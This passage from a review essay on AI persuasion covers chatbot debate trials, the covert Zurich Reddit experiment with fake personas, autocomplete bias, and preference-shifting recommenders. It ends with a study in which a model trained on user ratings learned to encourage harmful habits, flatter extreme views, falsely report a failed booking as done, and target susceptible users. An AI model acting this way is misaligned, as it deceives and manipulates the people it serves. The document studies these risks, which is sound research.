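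Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, appeared to have stronger evidence. Their 900 participants held short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, job status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81 per cent higher than when the opponent was a person without it. If the odds start out even, this raises the chance from 50 to about 64 per cent, an increase of about 14 points rather than 81.

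That comparison changes two things at once, because the opponent is both a machine and better informed. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information isolates the information's value. The original article reported a significant difference between the two, but in September 2026 *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) disclosed a calculation error in that analysis. The corrected difference is not significant by the usual standard. The data are compatible with personal information doing anything from slightly lowering the odds to more than doubling them.

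The large British trial is much more precise. It tested several methods of personalisation, including giving the model the participant's own explanation of their opinion and training models on people's politics and demographics. Overall, personalisation added 0.43 points (margin of error 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. The gain was small in conversation too, although *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* had suggested that personalisation might help more there than in a single message.

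The studies therefore disagree largely about how much targeting helps. Salvi and colleagues had about 150 debates of each kind, too few to measure a small benefit reliably, and their corrected result no longer contradicts the British one.

The experiments also differed in how much a chatbot could gain from personal information. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, so choosing the right argument for each participant could matter a lot. A chatbot that makes 25 claims will probably include a suitable one anyway. It can also learn from what the participant writes. Someone who types that a new tax would ruin her bakery has told the chatbot more than her age and education would. This would explain why personal information adds so little to a long conversation, though neither team tested this.

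Personal data may be more useful for deciding whom to talk to than for tailoring what to say. Working America seems to have gained votes by sending canvassers to people who were easier to persuade, and the chatbots moved opponents much further than they moved people who already agreed. A campaign that knew who was undecided could avoid many pointless conversations, even if it told everyone the same thing.

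### From the laboratory to an electorate

Suppose a conversation moves the people who have it by 10 points, and 2 per cent of voters have one. The electorate's average opinion then moves by 10 × 0.02, or 0.2 points, before any of the effect fades or the other side responds. The table changes one assumption at a time, using results from the trials where possible.

| Assumption | Effect on those who talk, in points | Voters who talk | Overall shift, in points |
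|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| The chatbot also has personal information | 10.4 | 2% | 0.21 |
| The most persuasive combination in the 2025 British trial | 15.9 | 2% | 0.32 |
| An American presidential candidate instead of a policy | 2.5 | 2% | 0.05 |
| Ten months have passed | 1.4 | 2% | 0.03 |
| One voter in a thousand talks | 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Half of all voters talk | 10 | 50% | 5 |

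The overall shift depends most on the share of voters who talk. The most persuasive combination raises the shift by about 60 per cent, and the passage of time cuts it to about a seventh, but the last two rows differ by a factor of 500. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note in their 2026 article that exposure to digital content usually varies far more than its persuasiveness does.

Nobody knows what the realistic share is. Participants in the 2025 trial could leave after two exchanges with full pay, but they stayed for seven on average. However, they had signed up for a paid survey, and most people don't spend their free time arguing about policy with a political party's software. Campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, and undisclosed AI accounts could reach people who would never knowingly start a conversation with an AI.

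Campaigns also don't need to reach voters evenly. If constituencies were equal in size and all the conversations in the starting example took place in a tenth of them, 20 per cent of voters there would have one, and opinion there would move by two points.

But a shift on a scale of support does not necessarily change a vote. Someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 30 out of 100 will probably still vote for the opponent, while someone who goes from 48 to 52 might switch. If the 0.2 points did correspond to percentage points of the vote, a candidate would gain 20,000 votes in an electorate of ten million. If all of them came from a single rival, the gap between the two would change by 40,000, which would decide only a very close election.

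Rival messages could cancel out even this shift. If the other side's chatbots are equally persuasive, the net shift is 0.1 points when they reach 1 per cent of voters and zero when they reach 2 per cent.

Someone who controlled a popular general-purpose assistant could have a larger effect. Suppose half the electorate used it and a slight slant in its answers moved those users by one point. The overall shift would be 0.5 points, more than twice that of the starting example, and no rival of similar reach would cancel it. The one-point figure is only an assumption, because the trials in the table measured models that openly argued for a position. But this case is closer than a party's chatbot to what the early writers feared, since users would have come for help with something else.

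### What the two sides can still dispute

The sceptics were right that opinions about a well-known candidate are hard to move, that effects fade and that information persuades better than psychological tricks. The people who gave the warnings were also right that a machine could outdo skilled human persuaders, at least in typed conversations between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that friends, doctors or experienced salespeople might do better than their debaters, and the result may not hold face to face.

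All of these figures come from one or a few conversations, but people return to an assistant every day, and repeated conversations could have a larger effect. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 10 points, a third of the effect remains after a month, and effects simply add up. A person who had one such conversation a month would eventually be 15 points from their original opinion just after each conversation and 5 points from it just before the next. In reality, they might get bored, run out of room to move or hear the other side in between. But if the effects do add up, the sceptics' best evidence, that a single effect fades quickly, is much less reassuring.

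## Whether people notice that they are being influenced

The early writers feared influence that nobody would notice, but in most of the chatbot trials, people knew that they were in a study and could see that their partner was arguing for something. Unnoticed influence is awkward to test because researchers would have to hide it from participants, which may wrong them.

### Undisclosed accounts on Reddit

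Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran accounts that posted AI-written comments on Reddit, a discussion site, without disclosing this to anyone. The accounts commented in ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies they find convincing.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, describes the procedure. A program discarded posts that needed knowledge of recent events, and the researchers randomly assigned the others to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post itself. Personalised replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the software drafted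 16 replies and picked one in a knockout tournament judged by a language model. An account then posted the winner after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes.

Personalised replies won a delta 18 per cent of the time, generic replies 17 per cent, and replies from the specially trained model 9 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for human commenters. With 478 posts, the gap between personalised and generic replies is far too small to distinguish from chance. The lack of a clear difference is consistent with the larger trials of targeting.

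The comparison with humans is much less reliable than it looks. People chose which posts to answer rather than being assigned them at random, and the human average includes every hasty reply, whereas each AI comment had been chosen over 15 others. The researchers also dropped posts that users later deleted, which were more than half of the 1,061 they had answered. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 AI comments, or about 8 per cent. Its count and the researchers' cover different sets of comments, and they are hard to reconcile without a published article. Users may also award a delta for a good point without changing their minds much.

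According to the summary, users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". This is the study's main evidence on whether people noticed, and it is suggestive because regulars on a forum devoted to argument read replies closely. But users who suspected a machine could have scrolled past without saying so, and the researchers didn't ask anybody. According to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, Reddit's automatic spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from others without telling the accounts' owners. The filters may have reacted to something other than signs of AI, though.

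The accounts also made up personal identities. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the forum's moderators released after the experiment became public. About 43 per cent claimed an identity that no program has, such as a profession, a nationality or a history of trauma, and 65 per cent appealed to personal experience. One account posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Jaidka and Ahmed did not study which comments changed minds, so nobody knows whether the false identities helped.

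The experiment also does not show whether hiding the AI mattered. Testing that would have required a group of posters who got the same replies, labeled as AI-written.

### The dispute over consent

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but thought the question was important enough to justify doing so, and said they had checked every comment for harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

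The university at first told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, though it had given the principal investigator a formal warning. Retraction Watch later learned that the university's ethics committee had made recommendations that the researchers did not follow. Reddit's chief legal officer announced formal legal demands (404 Media, *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*). The researchers then decided not to publish and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, permanently stopped using the data.

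The moderators objected that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, with no unwitting subjects. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) quotes their statement that people did not come to the forum "to discuss their views with AI or to be experimented upon". Testing on a downloaded copy is better for measuring how good the arguments are, but it can't show whether posters would have noticed the influence. The method Hackenburg and colleagues used in 2026 is a closer substitute for the secret experiment, because participants agreed to take part without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. However, people who have signed up for a study are probably more suspicious than people reading Reddit.

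Political operators can attempt covert influence without seeking approval from an ethics committee. Jaidka and Ahmed cite 2024 reporting on attempts that used language models, with generated comments and fake personas, some of which failed to gain traction. These failures are only limited evidence that such operations don't work, because a threat report can describe only the operations that somebody caught, and clumsy ones are easier to catch. They are still some evidence, since an operation that reached millions of people would have given many of them a chance to spot it. But they can't show how many accounts like the Zurich team's are still posting.

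### What a label changes

If hiding a message's source makes it more persuasive, a label that reveals the source should make the message less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Participants read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it.

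The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label made a difference of 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 2. The label might therefore have removed about a sixth of the effect, but hardly more. Messages labelled as AI did about one point worse than those labelled as human, which could easily be chance. Of the participants who got a label, 92 per cent believed it, so they had not ignored the labels.

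The group without a label was only partly in the dark. When asked, 39 per cent thought a person had written the message, 31 per cent thought an AI had, and the others were unsure. The human label is therefore the better imitation of the Reddit accounts, since it made nearly everybody believe something false about the author. Even so, it gained little. (Older participants were an exception. They responded about three points less to the AI label than to the human one.)

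*Labeling AI-generated media online* reports a different result for pictures. In two experiments, people believed the claim implied by an AI-generated image less when the post had a label. The larger drop was a quarter of a standard deviation, which would move a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 40th percentile. One likely reason for the difference is that a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it, while the quality of an argument for paying athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it.

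Most readers have to take news headlines on trust, as they do pictures. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that a label made people doubt headlines even when they were true or a person had written them. Results on health messages are mixed. The 2026 review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of false health claims less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. It also covers a study in which Ballot and colleagues had 554 people discuss Covid-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Belief in the theories fell further among people who thought they were talking to a human. Gallegos and colleagues cite another conversational study in which labels made no significant difference.

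These experiments suggest that hiding the source of a message matters when the audience relies on the source. The messages about athletes relied on facts, and the researchers had corrected the errors by hand. Gallegos and colleagues expect that labels could weaken personal appeals more. A comment that begins with the writer's own experience of assault would presumably lose most of its force if it were labeled as written by a program, but none of these experiments tested that.

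### Feeds and search results

People who use a social media feed know which company runs it, but they often don't know what the feed is meant to achieve, and they can't see why one friend's post is at the top and another's is missing. In 2014 researchers reported an experiment on Facebook that took advantage of this. They changed the emotional content of what users saw to find out whether emotions spread online. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, objected that such experiments require manipulating content on a massive scale, with unknown consequences for the people involved. They instead studied a random sample of Twitter users without changing what anybody saw.

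Observation has its own problem because friends tend to be alike. Two friends may both post gloomy messages because the same football team lost, rather than because one influenced the other. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used the weather to get around this. Rain changed the emotional content of what people posted on Facebook, and also of what their friends posted in cities where it was not raining. Rain in one city has no obvious way to affect the mood of somebody in a dry one except through a friend's messages.

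The result shows why steering might be possible, although nobody was steering these people. A company that decides which friends' posts appear can make a user's circle look more cheerful or more miserable than it is. McLuhan had wanted a computer to regulate national moods by changing the hours of television, and a feed allows much finer control. However, the studies measured the wording of messages, and a person who writes something subdued under a friend's sad post may only be trying to be polite. The wording also does not show whether people noticed that anything had affected them.

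Search engines raise the same problem in politics, as Introna and Nissenbaum had warned. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested this with a mock search engine in experiments published in 2015. Participants learned a little about two candidates and said which one they preferred. They then searched for more information, with results ranked to favour one candidate, the other or neither, and stated their preference again.

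The main measure in this research is the relative rise in the number of people who favour the promoted candidate. Like Vicary's popcorn figure, it looks larger than the same change in percentage points. The experiments also remove nearly all the conditions that sceptics expect to protect people from influence, since the candidates are unfamiliar, no opponent replies, and the researchers ask for a decision within minutes. They test how rankings could affect someone who knows almost nothing else about the choice, which may be true of voters in a local election but of few in a presidential one.

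### A writing assistant with an opinion

The clearest evidence of influence that people fail to notice comes from software that offers to finish a sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans were asked to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. For the others, a language model suggested a continuation whenever they stopped typing for three-quarters of a second, and they could accept it word by word with the tab key. Hidden instructions made the model suggest text in favor of social media to some of these participants and text against it to others.

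Participants who received suggestions from a model that favoured social media were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media was good, and the critical model had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted 11.5 per cent whole from the model. Those who spent four to six minutes on the task, more than enough for the five sentences required, still wrote posts that leaned towards the model's view, though less than those who rushed.

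A later survey found that opinions had changed too. In the unaided group, 35 per cent agreed that social media was good for society, compared with 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable model. These effects are small to moderate, and the researchers had chosen the topic because few people have entrenched views about it.

Most participants did not notice the model's slant. Only 10 per cent of those who already agreed with the model denied that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced. About a third of those who agreed with the model and a fifth of those who disagreed thought that it had inspired or changed their argument.

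That experiment used GPT-3, which is now several generations old. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others have since run two further experiments with 2,582 participants and newer, though no longer current, models (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, the assistant favoured standardised tests in education, and its users ended up almost half a point closer to that view on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a plain list before writing, and the list had a weaker effect than the suggestions.

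That comparison counts against the sceptics' prediction that machines would change minds mostly through arguments and information. The arguments were the same, but showing them in the middle of the user's own sentence made a difference.

Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent of users who accepted none of the suggestions. These users chose to refuse the help, so they are not a random sample. But Jakesch and colleagues had found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with the model, so the refusers probably leaned against standardised tests from the start. Self-selection is therefore less likely to explain why they ended up closer to the assistant's view.

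Weeks before the second experiment, the researchers recorded each person's opinion on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The views of people who used a biased assistant moved towards its side, while those of people who wrote alone did not. Most users again found the suggestions balanced and denied that the assistant had influenced them. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, called this "the subtlest of manipulations" in the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

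*Reactive Writers* (2026) proposes an explanation for why users feel that suggested ideas are their own. The screen draws the user's attention to a suggestion. She can reject it, so accepting it feels harmless, and she then rewrites it in her own words. For example, if the assistant suggests "Tests give every child the same chance", she might add a story about a clever friend at a poor school. The paragraph is then about her friend, and she would defend it as hers. The explanation is plausible, but the research behind it was not designed to establish causes. Williams-Ceci also leaves open whether people adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or merely have one side's points fresher in their minds.

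### Why a "no" is weak evidence

These findings depend on what people reported. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed that the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", and that the assistant had "inspired or changed my thinking and argument". Agreement with the first statement depends on what participants consider fair as much as on what they notice. Someone who thinks social media is wonderful may notice that the suggestions list only its benefits and still consider them fair. This would help explain why users who disagreed with the model were three times as likely to object.

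The second statement has a subtler flaw. A person who says "no" may be right, because an average shift does not mean that everybody moved. In the 2023 experiment, the assistant need have changed the answers of only about ten people in every hundred to produce the difference between 35 and 45 per cent. At least twice that many said that it had affected their argument. Everyone whose answer changed could have been among them, and everyone else could have been correct. It's more likely that many people moved a little without realising, but the percentages alone can't establish this.

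The second 2026 experiment measured opinions in advance, which allows a better test. Researchers can check whether people who deny any influence changed their opinions more than people who wrote alone. If they did, some of the denials must be wrong, but the test would not identify which ones, because people's answers to the same question drift from week to week.

What people say about themselves also depends on how they are asked. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students made decisions with advice from ChatGPT, and some also had to reflect on how they were using it. Those who did not reflect explained their results in a more self-serving way, averaging 0.42 on an index of this bias, compared with 0.21 for those who did. Admissions of influence can be unreliable too, because asking people whether the assistant changed their minds suggests that it might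 have.

### Whether it helps to know

The second 2026 experiment also tested whether concealment mattered. The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards. Neither approach detectably reduced the shift in opinion. Williams-Ceci, who had expected the warning to work, now wonders whether it would have to appear alongside each suggestion.

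Warnings do work in other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes three experiments in which people sorted items into categories with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. In two of them, warned participants made fewer errors and were less likely to pick up the AI's bias. In the third, warned participants still followed bad advice while they had it, but they were less likely to repeat the mistakes afterwards on their own. The obvious difference is that a sorting task has right answers, so a person who distrusts the AI can look at the item again. Someone writing about the death penalty can't check her opinion that way, and she may not be able to tell which of her thoughts the assistant prompted.

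The hidden effect therefore has the best support of the three kinds of covertness. Two teams with overlapping members found it in three controlled experiments, on several topics and with different models, although the findings cover only the short term and rely partly on self-reports. Hidden sources also exist, and on Reddit they went unchallenged for four months. The feed and search studies mostly show that there is an opportunity to pursue hidden aims.

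The evidence mostly suggests that concealment does not make influence stronger. Labels hardly weakened good arguments, and warnings did not weaken the effect of biased suggestions. In the experiment by Fogg and Nass, flattery worked even on people who knew it was empty. The exceptions are cases where the audience has to trust the source, as with a photograph, a headline, and probably a personal story.

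Dubarle had expected people who notice the steering to react. In these experiments, people who were told about it mostly carried on as before, but they had little opportunity to do anything else. Outside the laboratory, people can switch the assistant off, leave the site or make a rule, as ChangeMyView had done by banning AI. If the Zurich accounts had disclosed that they were AI, the moderators could have removed their comments, however persuasive the arguments were.

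## Whether influence arises without anyone intending it

Researchers chose which way the biased writing assistants and the Reddit accounts would push people. Lem's regulator did harm while pursuing a harmless goal, though nobody had chosen which way it would push people. Recommender systems are a natural place to look for similar unintended influence, because they try many options on millions of people and get results within seconds.

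### How a system could learn to change its users

A preference shift happens when a system meant to serve a user's wants changes those wants. Suppose a video site shows a user one item in each of three rounds. It can show a mainstream music clip, which she clicks on 50% of the time, or an episode of a conspiracy series, which she clicks on only 30% of the time at first. Once she has seen one episode, she clicks on later ones 80% of the time.

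| Plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M every time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| M first, then X | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| X every time | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

A system rewarded for each round separately compares 0.5 clicks with 0.3 and shows M, then faces the same choice in the next round and shows M again. A system rewarded for the total does better by giving up 0.2 clicks in the first round to gain 0.3 in each of the other two. It only has to try both plans often enough to find that one gets more clicks, and it needs no concept of a conspiracy theory or a user to do so.

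The result depends on how much weight the system gives to future rounds. If it gives each round less than about 46 per cent of the weight of the one before, M is again the better choice. Such a system won't take an initial loss to make X more valuable, but if it shows X once by accident and then detects that X has become worth 0.8, it will keep showing it.

The clicks also don't show whether the user acquired a taste she would rather not have or discovered something she would always have enjoyed if she had known about it. A site that introduces someone to rock climbing could produce the same numbers as one that gets her hooked on conspiracy theories.

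### When short-sightedness fails

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that making a system short-sighted can fail to stop it from influencing its users, even if nobody changes its goal. They call an incentive "hidden" if a learning program behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a program played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the program half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. A program that maximizes only its current score should therefore never cooperate, and simple learning programs behaved that way. The researchers then added a common technique called population-based training, which runs many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the programs often learned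 to cooperate, although each one still learned only from the current round. Programs that happened to have cooperated earlier scored higher, so the technique copied them. One standard learning algorithm started cooperating in three of five runs even without any selection.

The same could happen on the video site. Suppose it runs twenty short-sighted recommenders, and one has a quirk that makes it open with X. After three rounds, that recommender has the most clicks, and its copies replace the others. A company that tests several versions of its feed and keeps the one with the best monthly figures would be doing something similar by hand.

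Krueger and colleagues also simulated a small news site. Showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic, and users returned more often if they liked what they saw. Population-based training made the site's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. This happened only in systems that were already right more than 60 per cent of the time, which suggests that weak systems cannot find the shortcut. Moving the programs between different copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, solved the problem in the simple game but not in the news simulation. Because the researchers built the changes in interest into the simulated users, the results don't show how easily real people change.

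Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared short-sighted and long-sighted recommenders. Their simulated users' tastes could move around a circle, and users with tastes in some areas of it chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. Users also gradually adopted tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy. The long-sighted recommender moved users away from their original tastes and into one small region, and the short-sighted one moved them the same way, but much less.

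The researchers scored the items users chose by the users' tastes at the time and by their original tastes. On current tastes, the long-sighted system scored 7.49 and the short-sighted one scored 5.71. On original tastes, the long-sighted system scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one scored 1.99. The long-sighted system's users were the most engaged, but the items they chose would on average have had little or no value to them at the start.

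People's tastes change anyway, so a system that held them still would not be ideal either. Carroll and colleagues therefore also estimated how tastes would have developed under random recommendations, and trained a system that lost points for straying too far from either that path or the original tastes. Its score on original tastes rose to 6.21, but its engagement fell by about 30 per cent, to 5.28. A company might well consider that a large loss. Random recommendations are also a rather odd stand-in for having no recommender, since people don't choose what to read at random.

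### Russell's claim about social media

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the 2022 simulation study, had already claimed that this was happening on real platforms. Murray reproduces the passage, from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), in *Algorithms That Change Us*. Russell writes that for an algorithm designed to get as many clicks as possible, "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than to show people what they like. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

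Russell's warning depends on four claims: feeds change what people want, the change makes people more predictable, extreme views are more predictable than moderate ones, and the algorithms have learned to cause the change *because* it brings more clicks. The last claim separates his warning from the ordinary complaint that social media is bad for people. It is also the hardest to check, because a feed could make people more extreme simply by showing them what they already click on.

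Critics doubted that real feeds account for clicks far enough in the future. The jump from 0.3 to 0.8 in the worked example is very large for a single video. If each viewing of X instead raised later clicks by 0.01, a system that showed X every time would need 41 rounds to catch up with one that showed M. During those rounds it would have to connect a click today with a video from weeks ago, even though the user had also read the news, talked to friends and perhaps changed jobs. Showing people what they already like brings in more clicks immediately, and that gain could easily mask the later gain from showing X.

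The 2022 article partly supports the critics. Carroll and colleagues write that recommenders were traditionally short-sighted, but that training them for long-term engagement was a growing trend, with YouTube and Meta among those leading the work. They also write that the degree of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". Russell thus co-authored a much more cautious statement than the one he had made in his book three years earlier.

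One could fairly test his claim by training the same algorithm on users who do not become more predictable when they see extreme posts. If the algorithm promoted those posts just as much, their effect on predictability could not be the reason. Only the platforms have the data and systems to try this properly. Outside researchers have mostly asked the simpler question of what happens to people when the feed changes.

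### Changing real feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary of the study, reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms as a result.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, ran a similar experiment on X without the company's help. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. X let people choose between the two, so some participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and others the chronological one. This let the researchers study switching the algorithm on as well as off.

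Two other teams changed the ranking itself. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) had 1,256 X users install a browser extension in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for political violence. For a week, the extension moved posts expressing at least four of these attitudes down some users' feeds and added more such posts to others'. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the same technique on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. They tested five alternative rankings, one of which replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to find valuable.

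| Platform and year | Change to the feed | What people saw | What people thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Algorithm off | More political and untrustworthy content; on Facebook, less uncivil content | No detectable change in political attitudes or polarization |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm off | More posts from news outlets | No detectable change |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm on | More posts from conservatives and activists, fewer from liberal news outlets | More conservative views on policy and current events; no change in party loyalty or polarization |
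| X, 2024 | Fewer hostile political posts | 91 per cent less of such content | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale of 100 |
| X, 2024 | More hostile political posts | 23 per cent more of such content | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five alternative rankings | More conciliatory or surprising posts, or more news | Gap in warmth between the two parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

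A feed can change much of what people see without changing their opinions. In 2020, the researchers altered what people saw during a bitter election and found no political effect. In the 2023 data from X, news outlets supplied 27 per cent of the posts in the chronological feed and only 11 per cent in the algorithmic one, but people's party loyalties did not change. People who infer an effect on opinion from a feed's content alone are often wrong.

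### Why switching the algorithm off did nothing

Until the X experiment, the 2020 result looked like good evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence. Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation for it. People who switched to the algorithmic feed started following accounts it had shown them, especially those of conservative activists. They would keep seeing those accounts after switching back, because a chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had tried the algorithm contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

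This resembles the worked example, in which seeing X once changes every later round. Switching the algorithm off after someone has used it for years is too late to measure its effect on her. The user is also partly responsible, since she pressed the follow button herself and may be glad she did.

The algorithm affects attention even among accounts that a person already follows. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model in which users can see only accounts whose posts they have already shared. Removing the algorithm from the model lowers average engagement but spreads it more evenly, instead of concentrating it on the accounts that similar users favour.

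The shift in opinion on X was modest but not trivial. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 25 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed, a difference of 5.5 points (margin of error 0.8 to 10.2). Across all the questions about policy and current events, the algorithm moved a typical person from the middle of the group to about its 55th percentile. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the change.

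One reason for caution is that only about a quarter of the participants had started on the chronological feed, so the finding depends on some 1,200 people. Another is that these people had opted out of the algorithm, X's default setting, and might react to it differently from everyone else. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and similar traits, but they acknowledge that they could not rule out differences in personality.

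### Hostility and engagement

The 2024 experiments come closer to Russell's concern, because they changed how much hostile content people saw. The effects on warmth were small, and the margins of error in the one-week experiment almost included zero effect. But warmth changed in the expected direction both when people saw more hostile posts and when they saw fewer. Participants were also angrier and sadder while scrolling the more hostile feed, though not when Piccardi and colleagues asked them again afterwards. Most of them (74 per cent) noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X.

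If hostile posts attract more engagement, an algorithm designed to maximize engagement would tend to promote them. The evidence that they attract more is mixed. Stray and colleagues cite several studies, including one field experiment, in which toxic or hostile posts got more engagement. But Piccardi and colleagues found that the posts they had classed as hostile got no more engagement than other political posts. Political posts as a whole got more than non-political ones, so an algorithm might promote hostile posts just because they are political.

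The five alternative rankings reduced polarization by 0.03 standard deviations, which moves a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking, because it would also reach phones and give people who post a reason to write differently. That is plausible but untested. People spent about 20 more seconds a day on X with the new rankings, and slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit. They also reported somewhat worse experiences, and neither their well-being nor their knowledge of the news improved.

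These experiments show that the order of posts can change feelings and some opinions, but none shows that a platform's algorithm had learned to change people because doing so was rewarded. In the 2024 experiments, researchers chose the direction of the change themselves. In the others, nobody outside the company knows why the algorithm ranked posts as it did.

### Chatbots that learn from approval

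Researchers can see the process better when they train a chatbot, because they can set the reward and watch what develops. Many companies pay people to rate a model's replies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied a cheaper alternative, which is to train the model on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings that users can give after a conversation.

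The researchers started with a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, then repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. When simulated users wanted support for a destructive habit and rewarded it, the model learned to encourage them. When simulated users asked about politics, it learned to agree with them, however extreme their opinions.

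In another setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to say falsely that it had made the booking. Sometimes it instead tried to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather, although nobody had asked it to discourage travel. A user who stayed home as a result would not know that a broken booking tool had influenced her decision.

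The horizon objection is weak here because these conversations lasted only one or two exchanges and the reward arrived immediately, so the model did not have to sacrifice anything now for a gain weeks later. When Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and the behaviour did not get noticeably worse. Training a system to pursue only immediate rewards may keep it from slowly changing people's tastes, but it can still learn to tell them what they want to hear.

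### Finding the susceptible few

Most people would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to harm themselves, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy conversations with a group of users in which only 2 per cent gave good ratings for harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise that 2 per cent from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

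Suppose there are 1,000 users, of whom 20 approve only of encouragement and 980 only of honest advice. A model earns 980 thumbs-up if it gives everyone honest advice and 20 if it gives everyone encouragement. If it can tell the two groups apart, it can earn all 1,000 by giving each group what it approves of. The extra reward is small, but repeated training can teach a model to get it.

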